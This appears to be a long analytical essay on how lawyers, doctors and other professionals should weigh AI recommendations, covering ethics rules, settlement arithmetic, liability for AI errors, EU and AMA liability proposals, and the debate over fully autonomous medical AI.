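Most American states base their ethics rules for lawyers on the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association drafts. Under Model Rule 1.2, the client sets the goals of the case, and the lawyer must abide by the client's decision whether to settle. So if the client wants to accept a settlement offer, the lawyer can't reject it on an AI system's advice.

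The ABA's ethics committee applied the rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Competent lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and must check its output as closely as the task requires. They may not rely solely on a tool for work that calls for professional judgment. The committee thought lawyers might eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently, which leaves room for a duty to consult it. The committee also wanted lawyers to tell clients when AI would influence a significant decision, for example by predicting how a lawsuit will end.

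Suppose a defendant offers a client $80,000. A system predicts a 50% chance of winning $200,000 at trial, and the trial will cost her $10,000 whether she wins or loses. Her expected value, meaning the average result if many such cases went to trial, is

0.5 × $200,000 − $10,000 = $90,000

The average result at trial is $90,000, which is $10,000 more than the offer, so a system that maximised the average would recommend a trial. But the client would either gain $190,000 or lose $10,000. If she has little money and large medical bills, she may be right to take the $80,000.

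Economists often represent this caution by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to her. If she has *w* thousand dollars, going to trial is then as good as being certain to end up with

√((w + 190) × (w − 10))

thousand dollars, while settling leaves her with *w* + 80. The two are equal when *w* is 415. On this assumption a client with less than $415,000 should settle and a richer one should go to trial. For a client with $20,000 in savings, the trial is worth only about as much as a guaranteed $26,000. An insurance company on the other side can follow the average, because it has thousands of claims and its bad luck in some will offset its good luck in others.

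A lawyer who feared being sued for rejecting the system's advice might push this client into a gamble she can't afford. The average has a value judgment built in, that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. A client may also have reasons other than money. She might refuse even $120,000 because she wants a public finding that the defendant lied.

Even for a rich client, a small error in the estimated chance of winning could reverse the recommendation. If her true chance is 45%, the trial is worth exactly $80,000, and if her chance is lower, she should settle. A firm would need results from nearly 400 similar cases to estimate a success rate to within five percentage points. Most cases settle, so the firm can collect results only from the minority that don't, and those cases may differ from the ones that settle.

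An opponent could also exploit a duty to follow the system. Suppose the trial would also cost the defendant $10,000, so they would pay up to $110,000 to avoid it. If the defendant knows that the client's lawyer risks liability for rejecting anything above $90,000, they can offer $91,000 and refuse to go higher. A lawyer free to hold out might get $100,000. Doctors do not have this problem, because a tumour does not respond to what the law requires of a doctor.

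### What discretion is for

Discretion is a professional's authority to choose among several acceptable courses by judging the particular case, instead of applying a fixed rule or a system's recommendation. Overriding an AI recommendation is one way to use discretion. Model Rule 2.1 requires lawyers to exercise independent judgment and allows them to raise moral and economic considerations as well as legal ones.

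An old argument for discretion is that rules have exceptions. Aristotle observed that laws are general and that cases come up that the lawmaker did not foresee. An AI system that is usually right may be wrong about a lawyer's client, just as it may be wrong about a patient.

Discretion also leaves room for mercy, which means demanding less than one is entitled to. A landlord's solicitor might suggest giving a tenant in hospital another month to pay, even though the lease permits eviction now and a system designed to recover rent would recommend evicting. The landlord still decides, but might never have considered the idea without the solicitor.

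Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, found that a language model was less swayed by sympathy than judges were. They gave GPT-4o, now an old model, a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The versions differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but did not affect GPT-4o, which followed precedent, as law students had done.

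The judges did not clearly do better. The defendant's likeability was legally irrelevant to the appeal, and mercy that depends on how well a lawyer portrays someone is close to favouritism. But the law often allows officials to consider a person's circumstances, for instance when they decide on a sentence or whether to prosecute, and a system that ignored those circumstances would misapply the law.

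### Claims that look hopeless

Discretion also lets lawyers test new legal claims. A system that predicts outcomes learns from past decisions. If lawyers drop every case with low predicted odds, courts will never hear the arguments that might lead them to rule differently, and the system will have no new rulings showing that the odds have improved.

Modern negligence law partly depends on a case that a lawyer brought despite poor odds. In March 1929 a Scottish court rejected claims over dead mice in bottles of ginger beer. A few weeks later Walter Leechman, the solicitor who had just lost, sued another manufacturer on behalf of May Donoghue, who said she had found a snail in her ginger beer. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords ruled for her by three votes to two, and manufacturers have owed a duty of care to their customers ever since.

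However, clients pay for these experiments. At the prices in the settlement example, a claim with a 5% chance of success has an expected value of zero. If 40 clients brought such claims and the outcomes were independent, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would win, and the ruling might help thousands of people later. But about 38 of the 40 would lose $10,000 each. A lawyer shouldn't sacrifice a client to improve the law, so she needs a client who understands the odds and wants to go ahead, or someone else who will pay.

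This argument therefore counts against requiring lawyers to follow a prediction, but not against requiring them to tell the client about it. Donoghue could have heard the odds and sued anyway. A lawyer is also unlikely to be liable in negligence for bringing a weak claim at an informed client's request, and Model Rule 3.1 permits good-faith arguments for changing the law. Lawyers who earn nothing unless they win already turn away many weak cases. AI might even help new claims reach court by making them cheaper to bring. If the trial cost $1,000 instead of $10,000, the client would break even with a 0.5% chance of winning. The main danger would be insurers or law firms making lawyers refuse every case below some predicted chance of success.

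### Inconsistency, bias and self-interest

Professionals with discretion can treat the same case very differently. In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 American federal judges the same case files and asked what sentences they would impose. In one extortion case the answers ranged from three years in prison to 20. The sentence depended heavily on the judge, which is hard to defend as attention to the defendant's individual circumstances. Discretion often reduces accuracy too, as it did when the bail judges overrode an algorithm, mostly for the worse.

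Professionals may also use discretion for their own benefit. Suppose the lawyer in the settlement example will take a third of whatever the client recovers. She would earn about $26,700 from settling now and an average of about $33,300 from a trial, but the trial may take weeks of extra work. She therefore has an incentive to recommend settlement to every client, including the rich ones who should go to trial. If she charged by the hour, she would have an incentive to recommend trial instead. A client who can see the system's prediction has some protection against either incentive.

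Opinion 512 addresses part of this problem by requiring lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for the time they actually spend, so a client should benefit when AI turns ten hours of work into two. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes the opinion's acceptance of AI but argues that it "misfires" on fees. One drawback is that a lawyer who has to pass on all the savings gains little by saving time. Pressure from courts, as in *Cass*, might therefore help clients.

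Conflicts of interest are a particular worry in financial advice. In a study published in 2012, Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent people posing as clients to financial advisers in the Boston area. The advisers often pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had cheap, diversified investments. Over 20 years, $100,000 growing at 6% a year before fees becomes about $309,000 with an annual fee of 0.2%, but only about $241,000 with a fee of 1.5%.

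Removing advisers' conflicts of interest would not be enough to prevent bad advice. Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero found in 2021 that Canadian advisers made the same mistakes with their own money as with their clients', and kept making them after they left the industry. Many of them evidently believed their bad advice. An AI system that recommended cheap, diversified funds would correct their advice whether it came from self-interest or sincere belief.

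Finance is therefore a mixture of the medical and legal cases. There is broad agreement that high fees and poor diversification hurt most investors, so an adviser who rejects a system's cheap portfolio for one that pays her a commission should have to explain why. But how much risk to take depends on the client's circumstances. A client who will need the money for a house next year may be right to keep it in the bank even if shares have a higher expected return. The company that supplies the system can also have a conflict of interest if it sells funds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule on such conflicts in 2023 but withdrew it in 2025.

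### A risk score that nobody had to follow

Some experimental evidence shows what happens when professionals get a useful prediction but keep their discretion. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with child-protection workers in a Colorado county. Teams of about five met each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigated about 30%. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the workers could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The score was based mostly on the family's past contact with child services and did not include the new allegation. The workers didn't have to look at it, but their notes show that they did at least 73% of the time.

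The trial followed 4,681 children through hospital records. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046, so a difference this large would be fairly unlikely by chance). Admissions for injuries were 21% lower, but the evidence for that drop was weaker (p = 0.068).

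The workers seem to have achieved this by using the score as a quick summary of the family's history, which let them concentrate on what had changed. They were not following the score, since they investigated children with high scores no more often than before. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

The score may also have reduced bias. Without it, Black children with below-average risk scores were about 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, a gap that fell to about zero with the score. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

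The law did not allow Grimon and Mills to test an algorithm-only group, so they estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the children would have done no better than they did with workers who could see the score and ignore it. The two results were statistically indistinguishable, so they do not prove that the workers improved on the algorithm.

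They also considered requiring an investigation for children with very high scores, which is close to a duty to follow the score. Among children with a score of 20 whom workers chose not to investigate, the later harm index was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers could not see the score, but only about 0.1 above when they could. Letting workers see the score apparently prevented most of the harm that a compulsory rule would have targeted.

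The result may not carry over to stronger systems. The designers deliberately left the workers with information the algorithm lacked, and a system that could read the new allegation would leave them less to add. The workers also faced no penalty for ignoring the score. If they had expected blame whenever an uninvestigated child with a score of 20 came to harm, they would probably have investigated more of those children and had less time for children with low scores but alarming new injuries.

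## Who answers when a professional follows AI and harm results

If courts push professionals to follow AI, more of the patients and clients who are harmed will be those whose doctor or lawyer followed it. They may have nobody to sue if everyone involved reasonably trusted the wrong recommendation, whereas a professional who wrongly overrides the AI is an obvious person to sue. Comparing error rates does not capture this disadvantage.

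### What an injured person may want

In 1994 Charles Vincent, Magi Young and Angela Phillips published a survey of 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action over medical care. Money was one motive, but many also wanted an explanation, wanted staff to answer for what they had done, and wanted to stop the same thing happening to someone else. Accountability can therefore mean compensation, an explanation, or a sanction that makes a repeat less likely.

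Compensation, explanation and punishment can come from different places. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with her family within two weeks. Federal investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that the employee meant to be watching the road was looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged only the employee, who received three years' probation in 2023.

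### A clot that the system missed

Suppose a 45-year-old man arrives at a hospital short of breath, and a radiologist reads a CT scan of his lungs with the help of an AI system. Like the clot detector described earlier, the system finds 94% of clots, and about one in 500 of its all-clears is wrong. It clears this man's scan. The radiologist sees a faint shadow and would normally repeat the scan, but she accepts the all-clear because she knows how reliable the system's all-clears are. Two days later, a large clot stops his heart. He survives with brain damage and needs $2 million of care.

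The patient would probably sue the radiologist first. Her defence would be reasonable reliance, which means a competent colleague would also have trusted a validated system. If the law requires doctors to follow the system, he has no claim against her because she did what it required. If the law only requires doctors to consult the system, he can argue that a careful radiologist would have pursued the shadow. His best evidence would be a note recording her doubt, but doctors who worry about lawsuits have a reason not to write one. Without that note, he may get neither compensation nor an explanation of what happened.

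A hospital normally pays for its employees' negligence, but if the radiologist was not negligent, it owes nothing for her actions. The patient would have to show that the hospital itself was careless. American courts have accepted such claims since *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), in which an Illinois hospital had to pay a teenager who lost a leg after staff failed to act on signs that his cast was too tight. A hospital that installed an AI system without testing it on its own patients, or ignored reports of missed clots, would be open to such a claim. The radiologist's hospital tested the system, trained its staff and installed every update.

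A developer's contracts may protect it from liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Patients don't sign such licences, but a developer can still use one to argue that the diagnosis was the doctor's responsibility.

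Other contracts contain indemnification clauses, under which one party promises to cover the other's losses if somebody sues. A developer can use one to pass its legal costs to the hospital. In an opinion piece for KevinMD (2026), a writer objects that vendors put all the risk of their models' mistakes onto clinicians' licences. The writer argues that this might have been tolerable for scheduling software but not for software that writes suicide risk assessments, and wants vendors to indemnify clinicians instead.

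The patient could also try a product liability claim, which sometimes makes a manufacturer pay without proof that it was careless. American courts have often held that software is not a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother whose son was allegedly murdered by a released defendant sued over a risk score used in bail decisions. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the score was neither a tangible object nor sold commercially. Courts may be changing their approach. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a chatbot app go ahead.

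Even if the clot detector counts as a product, he has to show that it was defective. Many courts ask whether the developer could reasonably have chosen a safer design. One missed clot does not prove that it could have, particularly if no competing system would have found the clot either. He could argue that the developer failed to warn about blurred scans, but the maker of a medical product can usually meet its duty to warn by telling the doctor.

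The injured patient may therefore get no compensation, even though nobody disputes that the system was wrong. Patients already face this when a sensibly prescribed drug has a rare side effect. AI could make it much more common, because it replaces mistakes that a more careful doctor could have avoided with mistakes that extra care would not have prevented.

### Errors that users cannot foresee

*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) mainly worries that people injured by AI will regularly lose in court, though it accepts that AI may reduce the number of injuries. Negligence law holds people liable for harm they could have prevented by taking more care, but a person can take care only against dangers she can anticipate. Many AI tools are useful precisely because they find patterns that people cannot see, so the user often cannot tell a brilliant answer from a mistaken one. Errors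 then stop being anyone's fault and become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology".

Courts usually fix problems like this over time, as they learn what careful use of a new machine looks like. Selbst doubts that they will do so with AI unless legislatures require systems to be transparent and interpretable. Companies keep the details of their systems secret, the systems behave differently in different settings, and developers change them quickly. By the time a court has decided what a careful user of one version would have noticed, hospitals may be using a different version.

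One reply is that negligence law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how an accident will happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in an unexpected explosion. He won because the workmen who left the lamp could have predicted burns, although they could not have predicted an explosion. Similarly, a hospital that buys a system with a 94% detection rate knows that the system will miss some clots.

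But this only gets the patient past the first obstacle. The hospital foresees about two missed clots in every 1,000 scans but cannot know which patients will be affected, and accepting that rate is not careless if its radiologists would have missed more. The reply works when someone could have lowered the rate with fairly little effort or expense. If the developer's records showed that most misses came from blurred scans, for example, it could have made the system refuse to clear such scans, but the patient would need those records to prove it.

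Patients could still be better off overall. In the earlier example, radiologists misread 60 of 1,000 scans and an AI system misreads 40. If every misreading injures someone, the system prevents 20 injuries. If 20 of the radiologists' errors were careless and those 20 patients all received full compensation, 40 people go uncompensated with or without the system, and the financial saving goes to the insurers. In reality, most victims of negligence never sue. If only two of the 20 would have been paid, the number of uncompensated injuries falls from 58 to 40. Because the existing system compensates so few people, the loss Selbst describes is smaller than it first appears, but the few who would have been paid still lose their compensation.

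### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite mistake, blaming the people near a machine too much. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that human operators can protect a technological system by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

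One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at cruising altitude, stalled the plane. They made mistakes, but years of automation had left them poorly prepared to take over in an emergency.

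The Uber employee in Tempe is a less sympathetic example, because she could have watched the road. Still, Uber had given her the job of monitoring a machine that almost never needs intervention, which people are known to do badly. A radiologist who checks hundreds of correct all-clears a week has a similar job.

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers apply this kind of concern to doctors in *Calibrating AI Reliance* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025). A doctor with an AI assistant can err by trusting it when it is wrong or by doubting it when it is right. People expect her to avoid both errors, which means knowing in each case whether to trust it. The three researchers call this a superhuman dilemma and fear that it will add to burnout and to the errors that AI was supposed to prevent. They want hospitals to share the burden by giving doctors checklists for weighing AI advice, practice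 on simulated cases and feedback on how their decisions turned out.

Their argument does not excuse every doctor who follows a system. Some errors are plain, like the planted ALS diagnosis that cited a test result nobody had given the physicians. A doctor who accepts one of those has missed something an ordinary careful person could catch. But it is unreasonable to expect the radiologist to have caught the clot. She had a faint shadow to weigh against the system's record of 499 correct all-clears in 500, and she could not have known that this case was the exception.

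Selbst expects users to escape liability and Elish expects them to take the blame, and both can be right about the same case. The radiologist might spend three years as a defendant, and see her name in the newspaper, before a court finds that she acted reasonably, which would leave the patient without compensation despite all she had suffered. In the experiments, mock jurors tended to be more lenient towards doctors who had followed a system, which suggests that Elish's worry applies more to doctors who override one. But those jurors could not blame a hospital or developer instead.

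### The European rule

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives patients a better claim against the developer. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on a remote server. A patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless.

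Several of the obstacles in the clot case become smaller under these rules:

- A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a patient who shows that a defect is likely can have the court presume it. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.
- A contract cannot take away the injured person's rights, so a licence that left the final decision to doctors would not defeat the claim.
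- The developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the doctor also contributed to the injury.

The directive does not make the developer pay for every wrong answer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court could decide that people are entitled to expect only what the developer advertised, such as a system that detects 94% of clots. This patient might then lose in Paris, as he would in Alabama. Developers can also escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state chooses to hold them liable anyway.

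Going further and making AI developers pay for every error would be safe for patients only if the same rule covered the human errors that AI would replace. If a missed clot does $100,000 of harm on average and the system misses about 1.8 clots in every 1,000 scans, a developer that had to pay for all of them would need to charge about $180 more per scan. Radiologists working alone might miss three clots in every 1,000 scans without being careless, and the hospital would owe nothing for those misses. A hospital that looked only at its budget would then do without the system, and more clots would go undetected.

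The new rules leave other gaps. Systems already on the market generally stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. Claims against a doctor or hospital for careless use of AI still depend on each country's law, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made such claims easier to prove. Britain, which has left the EU, still uses a 1987 statute based on the 1985 directive.

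### What American doctors are asking for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, published a framework for clinical AI liability on 29 October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the framework gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that doctors should not be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when they have no control over so much of how a system is built and installed. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

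Dividing responsibility by control is sensible, but a patient could still lose out if each defendant blames the others. Suppose the man with the clot wins, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 20% each to the hospital and the radiologist. In many American states, each defendant pays only its own share, at least in some cases. If the developer is a start-up that has gone bankrupt, the man collects only $800,000 of his $2 million. He would do better under a rule that let him collect the full amount from any of the three and left them to divide the cost among themselves.

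If the developer is liable but an indemnification clause requires the hospital to cover its losses, the patient still gets his money. But the developer, the only party that can fix the software, has less reason to do so. Banning such clauses would therefore help future patients more than the injured one.

In November 2026 the AMA called for state and federal laws that would go further and shield physicians who had used an AI product as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants injured patients to bring claims against manufacturers and vendors, and possibly health systems, instead of suing the doctor for malpractice. Organisations that require a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

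The AMA's position is strongest on compulsory tools. A hospital that requires its radiologists to use a system chose that system and can test it, but the radiologists can't do either. The AMA also gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may be unable to check. Holding her liable for the error would punish her without improving the next recommendation.

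The effect on patients depends on whether legislatures pass the whole package. With compulsory insurance and a workable claim against the developer, the man with the clot would lose a defendant who probably did nothing wrong but gain one that can pay. If legislatures passed only the shield, he would lose one of his three possible defendants and gain nothing. That could easily happen, because an influential lobby supports the shield and the other parts have opponents. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how systems perform.

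Doctors also have an interest in the liability shield, which would cover a large share of American medicine. More than 80% of physicians now use AI at work, up from 38% in 2023 (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). The AMA argues that worry about liability makes physicians hesitate to adopt AI, which is a fair point if the tools help patients. But it also wants AI to remain a tool under doctors' control, and one speaker on an AMA panel covered by Medical Economics said that physicians who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". Doctors can't easily claim authority over a decision because they are responsible for it and then ask to be protected from that responsibility. Selbst raises a similar objection to moving these claims into product liability, which would let professionals shed their duty of care by buying a more advanced computer.

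A shield that covered only doctors who followed AI would also increase the pressure to follow it. In the earlier hypothetical example, jurors would find against 75% of doctors who harmed a patient by overriding a system and 50% of those who did so by following it. The shield would reduce the 50% to zero, so following would always be legally safer, even when the doctor was nearly certain that the system was wrong. A legislature could avoid this by also protecting reasonable overrides, on the ground that a doctor who considers an advisory tool's recommendation and rejects it has used the tool as intended. It should also withhold the shield from a doctor who followed a recommendation that any competent colleague would have recognised as wrong.

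### Whether a doctor has to own the decision

Two physicians, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, argue in a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. They accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. But they think choosing a treatment has no single correct answer, because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Clinical trials also leave out many people with several illnesses, difficult circumstances or unusual goals. Departing from the technically correct answer is therefore often good medicine, and they write that "someone must answer for that deviation" (quoted in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026).

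They add that a doctor truly owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. A strict duty to follow AI would fail the first condition because her reasoning could not change the result, and a complete legal shield would weaken her stake.

The weak point in their argument is the claim that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs options differently from a system that faces no consequences. Accountability probably does change how she weighs them, but it doesn't always improve her decisions. Obstetricians who expected to be held responsible for an injured baby kept using monitors that did little for most mothers. When patients in American military hospitals could not sue, their doctors spent less and the patients did no worse, as far as researchers could measure.

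Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability in 1999 and concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically only when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a certain kind of audience. The audience must be well informed, must care about how the person reached the decision and not just the outcome, and must have views the person cannot guess. When people know what the audience thinks, they tend to agree with it. A malpractice suit meets these conditions poorly because it starts from a bad outcome and may end with a lay jury. If doctors come to believe that juries side with the AI, they will also have a good idea of the audience's views. A regular meeting in which colleagues reviewed both overrides and accepted recommendations would come much closer to meeting these conditions.

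Parsons and Rodman point out that a doctor who expects to see the patient again will consider which choices would preserve the relationship if things go badly. She would have that stake in the outcome even if the law never made her pay anything.

Someone who cares mainly about results could reply that victims need a defendant with money more than a doctor who feels responsible, and for compensation this is clearly right. An American doctor's insurance policy often covers $1 million per claim, half of what the man with the clot needs, and a large hospital or software company can usually pay more. Suing the doctor doesn't necessarily punish her, either. Kathryn Zeiler and colleagues found in 2007 that Texas doctors seldom paid any of their own money towards malpractice claims.

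Holding the developer responsible is often also the better way to prevent a repeat. If the radiologist becomes more careful, her own patients may benefit. If the developer corrects how its system handles blurred scans, patients benefit in every hospital that installs the update. But a company may decide that paying occasional claims is cheaper than fixing the problem, so regulators still need the power to make it act.

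New Zealand separates compensation from discipline. A public insurer compensates people for treatment injuries whether or not anyone was negligent, and the statute covers failures of equipment used in treatment. In exchange, injured people generally give up the right to sue for compensation. A commissioner investigates complaints, and a tribunal can discipline practitioners. If an AI system missed a clot while performing as well as its maker promised, people could still dispute whether it had failed, but the patient would not have to decide whom to blame before getting help.

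One drawback of moving liability to institutions is that whoever pays for mistakes will want a say in the decisions. In 1993 advisers to President Clinton considered making health plans liable for malpractice in place of individual doctors. Doctors' groups objected, partly because they feared doctors would lose their independence. A hospital that had to pay for every harmful override could order its staff to stop overriding the AI, and a doctor can resist a distant threat of a lawsuit more easily than an instruction from her employer. If the allegations are true, the care coordinators at naviHealth were under that kind of instruction.

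An institution also cannot supply every kind of explanation. The developer may be able to run the man's scan through the same version of the software again and find out why it missed the clot, whereas no one can check a radiologist's memory that way. But if the pianist had taken the chemotherapy and lost the feeling in her fingers, she would ask why her doctor thought that risk was right for her. The developer could not tell her, having never met her. Her doctor could answer only if the doctor had thought about it at the time, and hearing that the system recommended the treatment would tell the pianist very little.

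## The case for removing the professional from the decision

Parsons and Rodman want a doctor to own every treatment decision. In August 2026, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argued nearly the opposite in the medical journal *JAMA*. It is by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the researcher Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, who runs an AI medical company. They think that AI working alone will probably give better care than doctors, including doctors who use AI, and that people who correct its work will make the care worse. They therefore expect that fully replacing doctors will serve patients better, at least for some tasks.

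### What AI may do better alone

The essay covers five tasks: getting relevant information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. The table shows some of its main evidence, as reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

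| System | What researchers measured | AI alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE (Google) | Favourable ratings for drawing out the complaint, 159 simulated consultations | 97% | 50% |
| AMIE (Google) | Appropriate treatment, simulated consultations | 90% | 37% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Correct diagnosis ranked first, complex written cases | 60% of 377 | 15.9% of 302 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Median score for diagnostic reasoning, written cases | 92% | 76%, using GPT-4 |
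| Voice assistant | Median time for diabetic patients to reach the right insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

The essay also cites the Microsoft system that did well on difficult journal cases, where the tests it ordered cost 19.1% less per case than those the physicians ordered.

Only the insulin trial in the table treated real patients. It had 32 patients, and the assistant adjusted the dose of one drug.

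Emanuel and his co-authors base their argument that human review does harm on the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The 2025 review found that teams of doctors and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat whichever of the two did better alone. This finding is weaker than the essay's claim, because it suggests only that doctors added nothing measurable. That is a reason not to pay for their review, but it isn't evidence that the review does harm.

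The essay suggests that professionals may wrongly override AI because they distrust it or because relying on it has weakened their skills. People tend to distrust advice from algorithms even after hearing that it is more accurate, and experts distrust it most. In a 2025 Polish study, endoscopists working without AI found growths in 28% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted it and in 22% afterwards.

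Emanuel gives a simpler reason in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026). If AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. That fits the earlier arithmetic, in which doctors have to override a system more selectively as it improves. But none of the systems in the table is that accurate. OpenAI's o3 failed to rank the correct diagnosis first in 40% of its cases, so a reviewer who can spot its errors would have many to correct.

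The authors expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030. Newer models have already replaced the ones in these studies, so the forecast may prove cautious about AI's ability, but regulators, insurers and courts could easily take longer.

Some of the authors would profit if the forecast came true. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, the AI primary-care company that Neal Khosla runs. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in healthcare companies. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who partly agrees with the essay, replies that most *JAMA* essays are by people who profit from what they recommend.

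Readers have reason to check how the authors chose their evidence. They dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, yet they kept the GPT-4 result in the table. This is more defensible than it looks, because if an old model beats doctors, a better one probably will too, whereas an old model's failure is weak evidence about its successors.

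### Actors, volunteers and real patients

The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the essay's claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not examine real-world medicine. Emanuel accepts that AI needs far more testing in clinics. He says unsettled rules on liability, regulation and payment are holding it back.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, replied in the essay *On Straw Men and Doormen*. He agrees that when AI is given "a curated set of facts", it will often outperform doctors, and doctors may hinder it. But patients usually don't know which facts matter, so a doctor has to draw out the relevant ones.

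Wachter cited an Oxford experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues in which nearly 1,300 members of the public read about an imaginary illness and used a chatbot to work out what it was. When the researchers gave the chatbots the full description, the chatbots identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but the people using them did so less than 35% of the time.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered in a piece that Wachter (2026) published as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They call the Oxford experiment "just a bad study" because its participants were describing somebody else's symptoms. One participant read about the worst headache of a patient's life and told the chatbot about a bad headache. They say a real patient would have used the stronger words. They also point to AMIE, which questioned its patients better than the physicians did.

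They are right about the headache, but a frightened patient may also leave out something important, or not know that last month's fall is relevant. AMIE's patients were actors who had learned a case and could answer questions about it consistently. A commenter on Prasad's post makes a similar point about medical records, which researchers usually test models on only after someone has tidied them. He once saw a live record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening.

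Emanuel and Baker-Butler have stronger evidence in Dan Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 real visits to an online clinic. An AI system interviewed each patient and recommended what to do. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and made the decision. According to Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, the physician and the AI gave different advice in 199 visits. In 111 of these, at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The worse advice came from the physician in 71 of those visits and from the AI in 40.

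If the physicians had adopted the AI's advice, 71 patients would have had better advice and 40 worse. That supports the essay's argument, as does the fact that the AI had gathered the facts itself. But although the physicians could see the AI's recommendations, they may not have read them, so in some of the 71 cases they may have overlooked the better advice rather than rejected it. The patients also had common complaints, and Zeltzer's team concluded only that a well-designed AI tool could help clinicians make decisions.

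Better advice may not make patients healthier either. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* draws on decades of attempts to improve hospitals, which often improved measurable steps of care without improving patients' health. It cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics where an AI assistant improved clinicians' written diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often. The clinicians made the final decisions, so the trial didn't test what AI would achieve alone. Both this trial and the Danish oximeter trial are still good reasons to judge an autonomous system by what happens to its patients.

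### Which parts of medicine

Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors and they think the two work best together. Radiology is also the source of the clearest evidence that jurors punish doctors for overriding AI, which comes from the experiments on missed bleeds and tumours.

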